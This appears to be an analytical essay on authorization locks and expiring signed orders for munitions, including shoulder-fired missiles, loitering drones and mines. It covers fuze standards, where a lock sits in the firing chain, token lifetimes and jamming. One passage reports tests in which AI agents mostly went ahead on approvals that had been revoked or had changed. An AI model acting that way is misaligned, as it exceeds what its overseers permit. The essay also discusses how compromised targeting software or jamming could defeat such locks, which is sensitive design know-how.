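The Grom's manufacturer, the state-owned company Mesko, also offers locks on the Grom's successor, the Piorun. In Defence24's *Polish Piorun MANPADS Exported to US and Provided to Ukraine*, a member of Mesko's management board says that the company's exported systems have an authorization system that Mesko tightly controls. Mesko's product page, *PIORUN MANPADS*, states only that the launcher "can be equipped" with one, so the lock seems to be optional.

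Ukraine has used the Piorun in combat since 2022. In August 2026, Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Norway were planning to buy several thousand more missiles, according to Defence24's *Polish Piorun MANPADS set for another NATO state* (2026). More than 80 percent were for Poland's forces. If Mesko puts the lock only on exports, fewer than a fifth of these missiles will have it.

### Zittrain's expiring weapons

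In 2014, the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and took enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including tanks and helicopters. In response, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, wrote *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* for Scientific American. In the version he calls simpler, each weapon with onboard electronics would stop working on a set date unless it received a coded renewal from a satellite. Existing digital signature technology could protect the renewals against forgery. They would arrive routinely unless someone had stolen the weapon.

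A thief could defeat an ordinary kill switch by shielding the weapon's antenna to block the shutdown signal. On a weapon that needs renewals, shielding the antenna would block those too, so the weapon would stop working when its current authorization expired.

The owner still has to choose how long each renewal lasts. A shorter renewal gives a thief less time to use a stolen weapon, but it also makes the weapon easier for an enemy to disable by jamming. Suppose a renewal lasts 30 days and the satellites send a new one every week. A stolen weapon will work for another 23 to 30 days, because its last renewal arrived at most seven days before the theft. A jammer has to block the renewals for just as long. If renewals last three days and arrive daily, both periods fall to two to three days.

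Zittrain discusses the worry that such a switch might fail, or that an enemy might hack it and disable the weapons. He notes that tanks start without a key because soldiers lose keys in battle, but replies that keys were the best technology of 1949 and that better options now exist. This reply is weak, because a soldier can also lose access to an electronic code. He argues more persuasively that locks might reassure governments into exporting more weapons, and that the world would be worse off than before if people then found the locks easy to get around.

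Schneier (2014) linked to Zittrain's essay in *Kill Switches for Weapons*, and many of Schneier's readers attacked it in the comments. The comments have no particular authority, but some of the arguments are good. One reader pointed out that a satellite jammer costs a few hundred dollars, so an enemy could cheaply keep a missile locked. Oktenli raised the same problem about lost links. But if the missile unlocked without the signal, a terrorist with a jammer could use it anywhere. This objection is serious for a lock that needs a satellite position at launch, but much weaker for one that uses a stored renewal, because the enemy would have to keep jamming for days or weeks.

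The same reader asked what would power the clock in a missile that may sit in a bunker for twenty years. Tarr would have the missile take the time from satellites at launch, but then the lock depends on a satellite signal after all. A thief who faked that signal with an earlier date might also make an expired missile usable again.

Several readers objected that anyone who holds a weapon for long enough can remove its lock. Zittrain has no full answer. One of the few sympathetic readers suggested a more modest use, keeping stored weapons locked until commanders unlock them before a mission. An enemy who overran a depot would then find most of the weapons locked, though he could still use any he captured in the field. Another reader thought locks could work only in weapons that need huge amounts of software to run, such as the F-35 fighter. He asked which country would buy a weapon that the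 United States could disable whenever it wanted.

### Who holds the switch

Zittrain considers three possible holders of the switch: the army that bought the weapons, the government that supplied them, and the UN Security Council. A supplier that kept the switch would be selling a service rather than a product. He concedes that many buyers would go elsewhere, but others might have no other willing seller. Tarr points out that somebody also has to own the equipment that renews the dates, and he suspects that deciding who may own it could be harder than building the lock.

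Buyers can worry about a supplier's kill switch whether or not one exists. The War Zone mentions long-standing rumours that American officials could remotely ground Pakistan's F-16 fighters. In March 2025, after the United States had suspended military aid to Ukraine, politicians and commentators in several European countries asked whether it could also disable the F-35s their countries had bought. The Pentagon office in charge of the F-35 denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. The dispute continued because the buyers depend on the United States for software updates and spare parts, and withholding those would gradually ground the aircraft.

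Some buyers seem willing to accept a supplier's lock, at least from an ally. A Mesko board member described the Piorun missile's tightly controlled authorization system while discussing a sale to the United States. An army would probably be less willing to accept a lock from a supplier in a rival neighboring country.

A buyer could avoid this dependence by holding the renewal keys itself. If Georgia's missiles had needed regular renewals, its government could have let the ones abandoned in 2008 expire without asking Poland. This arrangement would not have helped with the Stingers in Afghanistan, because the groups that kept the missiles would also have kept the keys.

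## Where a lock sits in a conventional munition's firing chain

A lock on a shoulder-fired missile can work at the trigger, because the missile hits or misses within seconds. A loitering munition may fly for an hour after launch, and the order to use it can lapse at any point in that hour, so its lock has to block a step that happens in flight.

The chain from choosing a target to detonation has four links:

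1. *Mission computer.* It steers the drone, runs the targeting software and determines when to attack.
2. *Fire command.* This signal triggers the detonator. It may come from the mission computer or from a sensor that detects the target or an impact.
3. *Safe-and-arm device.* It keeps the explosive train, the series of charges that leads to the warhead, interrupted until set conditions hold. Some devices use a physical barrier, while others withhold the energy that the detonator needs.
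4. *Detonator.* It sets off the first charge in the train.

A fire command can set off the warhead only after arming removes the interruption. A lock on arming therefore prevents detonation by any fire command, whatever its source. If only the mission computer's fire command were locked, an impact sensor could still set off an armed warhead when the drone crashed.

### What fuze standards already require

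American fuze designers follow the standard MIL-STD-1316, and NATO's counterpart is STANAG 4187. The American standard is in revision F, from August 2017, and work on revision G has started (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026, *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*). NATO issued its current text in June 2022.

Most of these requirements exist because soldiers and civilians died, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024). Most First World War fuzes relied on one safety mechanism. By the Second World War, designers had to make arming depend on two independent physical conditions, such as the shock of firing and the spin of the shell.

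In *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, Chris Janow, who chaired the board, counts two safety features as independent only if the failure or subversion of one does not affect the other and the two respond to different conditions. Velocity and acceleration do not count as different. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, Janow's 2012 preview of that revision, adds that a fuze may arm only after sensing conditions that occur during and after launch.

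The American standard also sets maximum failure rates, which Redington lists for launched munitions:

| Period | Arming too early | Detonating too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Safe separation is a distance from the launch crew. Janow's board set it at the distance where the crew has a one in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that has a 50% chance of breaking exposed skin. If an army launched all 10,000 of its munitions from tubes and they only just met the limits, about one would arm inside its tube and about ten would arm before safe separation.

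These limits protect the people who launch the munition. The previous revision, *MIL-STD-1316E*, counts failures from manufacture until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. The drone over the valley passed that point long before it detected the truck, so the standard would not count it as a fuze failure if the fuze armed and the drone destroyed the aid convoy.

The launch conditions also do not depend on who gave the order. A thief who launches a drone properly satisfies them, and so does an officer who launches one just after headquarters has withdrawn the order. *MIL-STD-1901A*, a related standard for rocket motors, comes slightly closer to addressing authority because it permits arming after "a valid launch or confirmation of the launch intent", but a thief also intends to launch.

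An authorization check has to be a third condition in addition to the two physical ones, because a drone with a valid order might still fall off a truck, and its warhead should then stay inert. There is a precedent in some fuzes for medium-calibre shells, where sensing the launch only makes arming possible and a command then arms the fuze at the burst point. Janow's board preferred this arrangement because the shells may pass over friendly troops. The command carries no proof of authority, but a designer could require such proof at the same step.

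### A check in the mission computer's software

The cheapest lock is a few lines of code on the mission computer that check the order's signature and time limit before the computer sends an arming command. This needs no new hardware, and the army can correct mistakes with a software update.

A lock that runs on the same computer as the targeting program would stop a drone from arming after its order had expired, provided the software was working correctly. It would also stop a thief who knew only how to launch the drone. But a faulty targeting program could overwrite the stored order, skip the check or send the arming command directly, and an attacker who took control of the computer could do all three deliberately.

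Fuze engineers already discount software in safety analysis. Redington describes a method in which analysts assume that a complex software path will fail every time, then ask whether the hardware behind it is good enough alone. If an accident requires two independent failures, its probability is the product of theirs. When a software check fails with probability 1 and the hardware barrier behind it fails once in 1,000 attempts, the probability of an accident is one in 1,000, so the analysis gives the software lock no credit for reducing risk.

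This is deliberately pessimistic, since most software works most of the time. A software lock could still prevent many ordinary operator mistakes, and an army that can afford nothing else should probably install one.

### A separate security chip

A security chip is a small processor with its own memory, built to store keys and check signatures. The mission computer would send its arming request to the chip, which would pass the request to the safe-and-arm device only if the chip held a valid order.

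A compromised targeting program could no longer arm the warhead by skipping a line of code. It could still do a good deal:

- It could attack any target inside the permitted area and time, including an ambulance.
- If the chip took the time and position from the mission computer, the program could supply false ones and stretch a twenty-minute order over the whole flight.
- It could discard a withdrawal that arrived through the drone's radio.
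- If any other connection could carry an arming command, it could go around the chip.

If the chip controls only the moment of arming, the warhead can stay live after the order expires. For example, if the order runs until 14:20 and the drone arms at 14:15 for an attack that it then breaks off, the warhead is still live at 14:30. The chip must therefore be able to make the munition safe again when the order expires, or permit arming only in the last seconds of an attack. At 30 metres per second, a drone that arms ten seconds before impact is 300 metres from its target. Late arming is also consistent with the rocket-motor standard, which calls for delaying arming as long as operations allow.

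### A check inside the safe-and-arm device

The strongest arrangement puts the check inside the safe-and-arm device, which stays safe unless it has both sensed a launch and verified an order. No command arriving on another line can then bypass the check.

The targeting program could still pick the wrong target within the order's limits, withhold messages, or fly the unarmed drone into someone. A lock on the warhead can't prevent such a collision, and a drone weighing several kilograms can kill by impact alone at 30 metres per second.

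This arrangement is the hardest to get approved. In Janow's preview of revision F, the parts that control arming must do nothing else. If a designer cannot isolate the safety features from other processes, every component that helps enable them, including software, counts as part of the fuze and must meet the fuze standard. The Army board certifies one configuration for one application, so a correction to the lock's signature-checking code could require a new review of the whole fuze. This is a serious drawback for a lock that needs updates to counter new attacks.

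Redington writes that reviewers need intimate knowledge of how a fuze works, with "no secret sauce". A lock based on digital signatures can satisfy them because the munition holds no private key to keep secret.

The best compromise is probably a security chip in the same housing as the safe-and-arm device, with its own break in the firing chain. The parts that sense the launch would work exactly as before. The munition could not arm until the chip closed its break, but closing it would not be enough to arm the munition. A defect in the chip could therefore keep a good munition from arming, but could not arm one in storage. The designers would still have to prove this to the review board, but that is much easier than proving that the signature code has no faults.

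### The separation principle

Any of these locks works only to the extent that the computer that selects targets cannot write to, reset or imitate the part that checks authorization.

If the computer could write to the lock, a faulty program could change the stored key, the clock or the limits of the order. If it could reset the lock, it might erase the record of accepted orders, and an old order would work again. If it could imitate the lock, it could send the "authorized" signal to the safe-and-arm device regardless of the real lock's output.

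Fuze engineers had reached a similar rule for safety reasons. Revision F, as Janow previewed it, requires designers to isolate the control of safety features from the munition's other processes. His board also allowed motion-sensor data to pass through the guidance computer to the fuze, but only if the computer did not modify it. A computer that processed the data became safety-critical and needed expensive certification.

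The mission computer can receive a signed order by radio and pass it to the lock, because any change to the order would invalidate the signature. Ordinary position readings are unsigned, so a lock that enforces a geographic limit must either have its own source of position or rely on the computer it is supposed to restrain.

An independent check can fail if it relies on the same data as the system it checks. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Or, who runs a company called STATE16, argues for an independent authorization step between an AI model and physical action. The paper gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second that needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. An obstruction hides part of the aisle, so the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, and an independent check should stop it. But if the robot's map is out of date and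 shows a clear aisle, a check that uses the same map will approve the movement.

This is what Or calls a silent failure, because the machine keeps running normally while its model of the world is wrong. The checks he proposes go much further than an arming lock, since they would also test whether the robot's model of its surroundings is reliable enough to act on. But his example applies directly to a drone whose navigation has drifted three kilometres. If the lock reads its position from the navigation software, both will place the drone inside the valley when it is over the next village.

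Even if the lock is separate from the mission computer, a fault in that computer can block a withdrawal of the order, without forging anything, if all messages reach the lock through it. The lock will then close only when the order's time limit expires.

### What small drones use now

Traditional fuze rules are hard to apply to a small quadcopter. Firing a shell from a gun subjects it to a shock far more violent than anything in a warehouse, but a quadcopter takes off about as gently as a soldier would pick it up. Some drones also return with their warheads, so their fuzes must become safe again.

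In Ukraine, soldiers and volunteer workshops have often made their own arming devices and attached them to warheads designed for other weapons. These devices differ from one workshop to the next, which makes it hard to add an authorization check and even harder to protect that check from the drone's other electronics.

US military fuze engineers have written new guidelines, JOTP-057, to standardize remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones. NATO's equivalent, STANAG 4809, was due for ratification in September 2026. Ostar-Exel and Picinic also cite a July 2025 memo from the defense secretary that gives weapons review boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. Because of that deadline, a lock that complicated the review would be unpopular.

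The Army's main project is a common connection between drones and warheads. DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Design Standard for Picatinny Common Lethality Integration Kit (CLIK)* (2025) is meant to let a soldier move warheads between drones without a separate certification for each combination. In February 2026, U.S. Army Contracting Command (2026) asked companies which compatible products they could offer.

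CLIK has four levels of integration, which affect how well a design follows the separation principle. At the lowest level, the drone only carries the payload, which has its own power, communications and ground control station, so a fault in the drone's computer has no obvious route to the arming command. At the third level, the payload can use the drone's communications, and the software that controls it runs on the drone's ground station. This saves weight and gives the soldier one controller instead of two, but it puts the drone's computers closer to the path of the arming command. The standard keeps "safety discretes" (lines for simple on-off safety signals) separate from the data connections, but this helps only if the targeting computer cannot switch those lines itself.

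The Army is also developing HEX, an electronic safe-and-arm device for small drones. *Drone Dominance 'R' Us* (Barth, 2026) reports that the device recognizes which warhead a soldier has attached, adjusts its safety and firing settings, and arms in steps, guided by prompts in the operator's goggles. It passed a test in spring 2026, and more tests are to follow. Barth mentions no authorization code. The arming sequence guards against operator mistakes, but anyone wearing the goggles could presumably follow the prompts.

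Interchangeable warheads strengthen the case for putting the lock in the payload. If the lock were in the drone, a soldier or a thief could move the warhead to a drone that has no lock, much as someone who captured a missile might swap its gripstock. A lock in a standard safe-and-arm device would stay with the warhead, and manufacturers could spread the design cost over a very large number of units.

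The next year or two may be a good time to add a lock, because drone fuze designs are not yet fixed. DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026) reports on an effort by more than 1,200 organizations to agree on a few safe fuze designs that industry can produce quickly. Ben Harris, who directs the consortium, thinks modified versions of proven systems could be ready in 12 months, while new fuzes would take longer. He expects manufacturers to object that some safety measures are too hard and will slow production, and they would surely object to a lock for the same reasons.

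### The price of three more steps

Suppose the lock adds three steps to every attack. The drone has to receive an order, the chip has to verify it, and the chip's break in the firing chain has to close. If each step works 98 percent of the time and the failures are independent, all three work with probability 0.98³, or about 0.94. Of 10,000 legitimate attacks, the lock would block about 590.

To carry out 10,000 attacks anyway, the army would have to launch about 625 extra drones, which would cost $1.25 million at $2,000 each. Each step would have to work about 99.7 percent of the time to bring the refusals down to 100.

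If the failures are passing glitches and the chip tries each step twice, a step fails only once in 2,500 attacks, and refusals drop to about 12. A broken part will fail both times, so it is better to find it on the ground. But testing the lock there conflicts with another fuze rule. Janow's board wanted built-in tests limited to checking that circuits were connected and did not support exercising the safety features. A separate chip makes ground testing easier. If the order is loaded before launch, the crew can test reception and verification while the break stays open. Only the last step then remains untested before flight, which means about 200 refusals.

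The average also doesn't show how the refusals are distributed. Janow defines a common cause failure as the failure of several components from one cause, such as heat. If 590 refusals occur at random over a year, commanders can usually send another drone. But a cold morning or a faulty batch of chips could disable every drone in one battalion and cause it to lose a battle, even if the yearly total is the same.

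Whether 590 refusals are too many depends on what the lock prevents. If it stopped six unauthorized attacks in the same 10,000 flights, each attack would have to be more than about 98 times as harmful as a refusal for the lock to do more good than harm. Hitting an aid convoy is easily that much worse than delaying a strike on an empty supply truck, but it may not be that much worse than failing to stop a tank that is about to overrun a platoon.

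How much a locked drone matters depends largely on whether there is time to send another. Against a parked radar, an operator whose first drone stays locked can send a second, and if the failures are independent, both will fail only about once in 290 attempts. A platoon under attack may not have time for a second drone. The lock is also less useful when an operator watching live video can break off the attack if the order changes, and more useful on a drone that searches alone for an hour and cannot receive new orders under jamming. An army could therefore reasonably accept a 6 percent refusal rate on long autonomous missions but reject it for drones that soldiers steer by hand to defend themselves.

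## Authorization tokens that expire

Wherever the lock sits in the firing chain, it needs an order it can verify. For the drone over the valley, an officer might sign an authorization token with the fields in the table below, listed in the order the lock should check them.

| Field | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The officer's key | A genuine signature from someone without authority |
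| Signature | Code calculated from all the other fields | Forged orders and altered genuine ones |
| Munition identity | 4071 | Use of one order for many drones |
| Serial number | 58 | Replay of an old order |
| Task | Mission 12, attack | Use of the order on a later mission |
| Start and end time | 14:00 to 14:20 on 7 October | An attack before friendly troops have left, or after the order has lapsed |
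| Area | Boundary of the valley | An attack on the next village |
| Target class | Military vehicles | An attack on a building or a person |

The lock looks up the signer first because it needs that person's public key to check the signature. It should not act on anything else in the message until it has verified the signature.

The lock stores the highest serial number it has accepted and rejects any order with a lower one, so it should store a new number only after checking the order's signature and the munition's identity. If it stored the number before checking the signature, an enemy could broadcast a forged order numbered one million. The lock would reject the forgery, but it would then also reject every genuine order with a lower number. If it stored the number before checking the munition's identity, an enemy could do much the same with a genuine order for another munition.

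The signer, signature, identity, serial number and task don't change during the flight, so the lock can check them once, when the token arrives. The time, the drone's position and its target do change, so the lock has to check them again just before arming. It can check the time with its own clock, but it needs a trustworthy source for the position. The lock has no camera, so it has to accept the targeting computer's classification of the target. The limit on target class therefore works only if the computer doesn't mistake, for example, a bus for a tank.

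A single token must pass all the checks. Suppose the drone holds one order for tanks in the valley and another for trucks on a road further north. A lock that checked separately whether any order covered trucks and whether any order covered the valley would let the drone attack the aid convoy's trucks in the valley. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the same mistake in software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks such as publishing code, and calls it evidence pooling. Each piece of evidence is genuine and current, but no one approved the combination.

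### Expiry, renewal and revocation

The lock can enforce a token's expiry using only its own clock, but a revocation message has to reach the drone. If no message arrives, the lock has no way to distinguish an order that still stands from one whose revocation the enemy has jammed.

Similarly, if the officer receives no acknowledgement, she doesn't know whether the drone received her withdrawal. The software shutdown procedure in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports such cases as "indeterminate" and never counts a timeout as success. Zhu and Wang point out that even after an acknowledgement, a message already waiting in a queue can still take effect. With an expiring token, the officer at least knows when her uncertainty will end. Once the token expires, she can tell the aid convoy that this drone's lock has closed, provided the lock works and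 its clock is right.

A renewal is a new token with a later end time, and if it arrives late it can keep an order in force after the order has been withdrawn. Suppose the officer signs a 20-minute renewal at 14:10 and withdraws the order at 14:12, but a relay drone delivers the renewal at 14:18. If the 20 minutes ran from delivery, the order would last until 14:38. The token should instead contain a fixed end time, 14:30, and the officer has to wait until the end time of the last renewal anyone signed to be sure the order has ended. A withdrawal should also make the lock reject every serial number issued so far, so that a renewal arriving after it has no effect.

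If a program at the command post signs renewals automatically whenever the link is up, the renewals show that the link works, but not that the officer still wants the attack.

It makes sense to let more people withdraw an order than issue one. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes a system that can reduce a software agent's autonomy without asking anyone but needs a human's authorization to increase it. An army could similarly let any officer in the area withdraw a drone's order. Withdrawals would still need to be signed, or the enemy could ground the whole fleet with forged ones.

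### Keeping time without a link

Drones often get the time from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or imitate. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that platforms depend more on positioning, navigation and timing as they become more autonomous. Of the three, timing is the easiest to provide on board. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by about 20 parts per million, which is 0.07 seconds in a one-hour flight and under two seconds a day.

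Drift is therefore a minor problem compared with deliberate interference. If the lock accepted the time from the satellite receiver or the mission computer during flight, a false earlier time would extend the order, and a false later time would end it early. The crew should set the lock's clock by cable before launch, and the lock should ignore outside time signals until the flight is over. If the lock loses power, it can't measure how long it was off, so it should treat every token as expired.

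The random number described earlier to protect against replay can also let the lock work without the two clocks agreeing. The lock starts a timer when it transmits the number, and the officer's signed reply makes the order valid for 20 minutes from that moment. If an enemy delays the reply, the drone only has less time to use the order. The exchange requires a two-way link, but the crew can complete it on the ground, and afterwards the lock needs only its timer.

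### How long a token should last

A short token lifetime limits how long an order stays valid after it is withdrawn, but a longer one makes it less likely that a legitimate order will expire while the link is down. Suppose that link outages last m minutes on average and that the link is equally likely to return in any minute, however long it has been down. The share of outages that outlast a token with a lifetime of T minutes is then e^(-T/m). If outages last ten minutes on average, about 5 percent of them will outlast a 30-minute token.

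| Token lifetime | Outages in which a fresh token lapses | Longest flight on a withdrawn order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 61% | 9 km |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 18 km |
| 20 minutes | 14% | 36 km |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 54 km |
| 60 minutes | 0.2% | 108 km |

The drone over the valley saw a truck ten minutes after the officer withdrew the order. A five-minute token would have expired by then, protecting the convoy, but a 30-minute token that arrived just before the jamming began would still have been valid.

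The last column gives the worst case. The link usually returns before a long token expires, and the withdrawal can then get through. If the officer withdraws the order just as the outage begins, the order stays in force for 9.5 minutes on average with a 30-minute token and 3.9 minutes with a five-minute one.

These figures assume that the token is fresh when the outage begins. If the drone receives a new 30-minute token only when the old one expires, the token will be half used on average when an outage begins, and the share of outages in which it expires rises from 5 to 32 percent. Renewing the token every minute lowers the share to about 5 percent again. Frequent renewal doesn't reduce safety, because a withdrawn order can still remain in effect for at most 30 minutes. But the command post must transmit more often, which makes the post easier for the enemy to find.

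The variation in outage lengths matters as much as the average. A hill may block a signal for a few seconds, while a jammer can run for hours. Suppose that 90 percent of outages last one minute on average and the other 10 percent last 91 minutes on average. The overall average is still ten minutes, but a five-minute token now lapses in about 10 percent of outages and a 30-minute token in about 7 percent, so making the token six times as long would help the army very little.

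The rate at which officers withdraw orders is a better guide to how long a token should last. Suppose they withdraw one order in 1,000 during each minute of flight, and an attack on a withdrawn order does 50 times as much harm as a legitimate attack does good. After 20 minutes without contact, there is about a one in 50 chance that the officer has withdrawn the order. The expected harm of letting the drone attack then roughly equals the expected benefit, so the token should expire.

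With these assumptions, the token lifetime comes to 20 minutes whether outages usually last two minutes or two hours. Near a town, where officers might withdraw orders ten times as often, it falls to two minutes. An army should therefore set the lifetime for each mission instead of using one for the whole fleet.

### Mines that expire

Armies have decades of experience with mines that expire. Many of the mines that aircraft and artillery scatter contain a timer that blows them up after a set period. Usually nobody can recall a mine once it is on the ground, so the timer serves the same purpose as a token's end time.

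*Amended Protocol II* (1996), the text of a treaty on mines published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), distinguishes two ways for a mine to expire. It can self-destruct by blowing itself up, or self-deactivate when an essential component, such as its battery, runs down for good. The protocol requires both features in anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, and in most hand-laid ones outside fenced and guarded areas.

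At least 90 percent of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still be active after 120 days, according to a Polish note on ratifying the protocol (Inforlex, 2003). If an army lays 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain active after the first deadline but only ten after the second, so the battery has to disable at least 99 percent of those 1,000.

The United States claimed much better figures for its own mines. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, most American systems had timers of four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Department of Defense said self-destruction was 99.99 percent reliable. At that rate, about 12 of the roughly 118,000 such mines American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War should have failed to destroy themselves.

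POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq* reports that the clearance contractor in Kuwait found 1,977 duds in one of seven sectors. Even if the other six contained none, the failure rate would be 1.7 percent, more than 160 times the claimed rate. The Department of Defense objected that the auditors had exaggerated the failures by confusing mines with other unexploded munitions. GAO replied that the department had supplied no data to challenge the main finding. Some of the duds may have been harmless because their batteries had run down. The exact rate is uncertain, but the claim of 99.99 percent reliability looks far too optimistic. A failure rate of 1.7 percent would still easily meet the protocol's 30-day limit.

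A timer that works correctly can also be set for too long. Human Rights Watch quotes a 1991 military warning that Allied troops were advancing so quickly that they might run into American minefields that were still active. The commanders who chose the timers had not expected their own side to arrive so soon. An officer who gives a drone a 30-minute token can also misjudge how soon friendly troops will reach the area.

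An arming lock should expire more reliably than a mine that has to explode to destroy itself, because the lock only has to keep the drone unarmed. Designers can borrow the idea of a battery that runs down by using a switch that stays closed only while the lock supplies power to it. If the chip fails, the switch opens and leaves the warhead safe. The drone may still crash with live explosive on board, which someone will have to clear.

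### Between the check and the explosion

An order can be valid when the lock checks it and invalid by the time the warhead explodes. Programmers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Santos-Grueiro tested it in 2026 with AI agents that fixed faults in software and then published the result. In twelve trials, someone revoked the approval before publication. The software itself hadn't changed, so a service that checked only for changes published it all twelve times, while a service that checked the approval in the same step as publication never did.

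Five AI models also did other tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed. When nobody told them about the change, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked it up. This is a good reason to put the final check in the lock rather than rely on the drone's mission computer to look for changes.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a similar barrier for software agents. Each approval covers one exact action and expires, and the barrier blocks the action if the check fails or times out. In the developer's own tests on a single computer, the barrier blocked all 10,000 attempts to reuse an approval for a different action and all 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy. But Fatmi reports that it covered only 99.93 percent of attempts in normal operation, and attributes the gap to faults the test program deliberately introduced. If the same gap appeared in a fleet of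 10,000 drones making one attack each, about seven attacks would escape the check.

An arming lock should also allow for the remaining flight time. If a drone is due to arm ten seconds before impact but its token has only four seconds left at that point, the lock should refuse to arm it, because the token will expire before the drone arrives. These final checks can be very quick because the lock has already verified the signature. Santos-Grueiro's complete check added less than a millisecond on average, during which a drone flies about three centimetres, although a small chip would be slower than his computers.

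The human part of the gap is much longer. An officer watching the convoy on a screen needs several seconds to understand what she sees and withdraw the order. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes that a system should hold for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization does not arrive. A loitering drone can do this by circling, though it flies 300 metres during a ten-second hold and may lose the target. The hold has to come before the drone dives.

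A software service can often ask the person who approved an action whether the approval still stands. When the service can't check this and act in a single step, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use grant that expires. A drone's token works in much the same way. A loitering munition destroys itself, so it can use its token only once anyway, but a drone that drops several bombs needs a token that limits the number of releases.

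### Returning permission slowly

So far, a token has ended only when its time runs out or someone withdraws it. Oktenli would also end it when the evidence behind it changes. In his August article for the Modern War Institute, he asks developers to list the conditions that must hold before a weapon may navigate, track or attack, including conditions on the quality of its position fix and the age of its sensor data. If a mandatory condition fails, the weapon loses that permission at once.

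Simply reversing this rule when the signal improves would cause what Oktenli calls permission flapping, in which the weapon repeatedly gains and loses permission as its readings hover around a threshold. A thermostat avoids a similar problem by switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so small changes around 20 have no effect.

Flapping is more dangerous in a weapon because an enemy can cause it deliberately. Suppose a jammer repeatedly runs for 20 seconds and then pauses for ten. If permission returns with the first clean reading, the drone can attack during each pause, and the enemy could time the pauses for when a decoy or a convoy is in view. If the drone needs 30 consecutive seconds of clean readings, it never regains permission.

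Oktenli's slow-recovery rule prevents the enemy from unlocking the drone at a convenient moment, but it also makes the drone easier to keep locked. Under the same 30-second rule, a one-second burst every 30 seconds is enough, so the jammer needs to run only about 3 percent of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming.

This drawback is smaller if the lock treats messages and sensor readings differently. A position fix becomes more credible when it stays consistent for 30 seconds, but a signature is either valid or not, so waiting does not improve it. The lock can therefore accept a new token that arrives during a brief gap in the jamming. This fits Oktenli's rule, under which fresh operator input is one way to restore permission. If the sensors are unreliable, however, the drone should still wait for better readings,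 even after it receives a new token.

A designer could use a version counter to end a token when its evidence changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading program that receives approval for an order under version 41 and queues it. New evidence then reduces the program's trading limit, and the counter moves to 42. The final checkpoint rejects the queued order because its version is out of date. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

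A drone's track of a moving truck changes many times a second, so a lock that cancelled the token at every update would never open. Shajari avoids this by advancing the version counter only when a change affects what the program may do. For a drone, losing the truck and finding another would advance the counter, but a small shift in the truck's position would not. The mission computer would have to report such changes, and a faulty computer might not. The counter can therefore further restrict the token, but the lock still needs a fixed end time that no computer can extend.

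Oktenli wants testers to plot a weapon's permissions over time while they jam and deceive it, and to check whether permission returns too early. He believes this approach is compatible with the US directive on autonomous weapons. He doesn't propose one recovery rule for every weapon, since a short-range defence against a mass attack and a loitering munition near civilians need different rules.

### Jamming as a shield

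Armies want autonomous drones in large part because the drones can resist jamming, so they have good reason to worry that an enemy could create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. A lock that closed as soon as the link failed would remove that ability.

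Oktenli replies that keeping full authority would only turn uncertainty into permission. This is convincing when jamming has corrupted the drone's sensor data or position estimate, but weaker when it has cut only the radio link. A drone with a clear view of a tank and a reliable position estimate still has good evidence about its target. The only uncertainty is whether the officer still wants the attack, and a token signed 15 minutes earlier is some evidence of that.

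Elsewhere in the August article for the Modern War Institute, he offers a better answer. A jammed drone could still attack some classes of target if several independent sensors on board agree, but it would need fresh confirmation from outside to attack others. An order might let the drone attack a tank that both its camera and its radar recognize, but not a truck, which could belong to an aid convoy.

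The token's lifetime also limits the protection a jammer provides. With a 20-minute token, a drone that loses its link immediately after launch can still fly 36 km and attack. The jammer protects only targets that the drone cannot reach and find in that time. A drone with the right receiver can also follow the jammer's signal to its source. Army planners could therefore shrink the protected area further by making the jammer a permitted target, although the enemy could respond by putting it on the roof of a hospital.

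## Spider, a munition that fires only on an operator's signal

An authorization token lets a drone attack for some time after its last contact with a human. Spider, a ground munition that replaced some of the US Army's landmines, follows a stricter rule and fires only when a soldier sends a command for that particular shot. The Army tested Spider for more than a decade, so there is unusually detailed evidence of the drawbacks of requiring a human command for every attack.

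The Army needed Spider because the US government announced in 2004 that it would stop using persistent landmines after 2010. Persistent mines stay lethal indefinitely and cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Spider was meant to replace the anti-personnel ones. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Spider XM-7 Network Command Munition* (2008) gives a budget of about $586 million for 532 systems and 263 sets of reloads, or about $1.1 million per system, including its share of the development costs.

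### From tripwire to grenade

A Spider field contains up to 63 munition control units, which soldiers place by hand. Each unit holds up to six small grenade launchers, so a full field has 378 launchers. One operator controls them all from a remote control station made up of a rugged laptop and a radio. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider*, the radio reaches about 1.5 km, and a repeater extends this to about 4 km.

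An attack goes through four steps:

1. The operator activates a unit, which throws out six tripwires.
2. An intruder touches a wire, and the unit sends the operator an encrypted signal.
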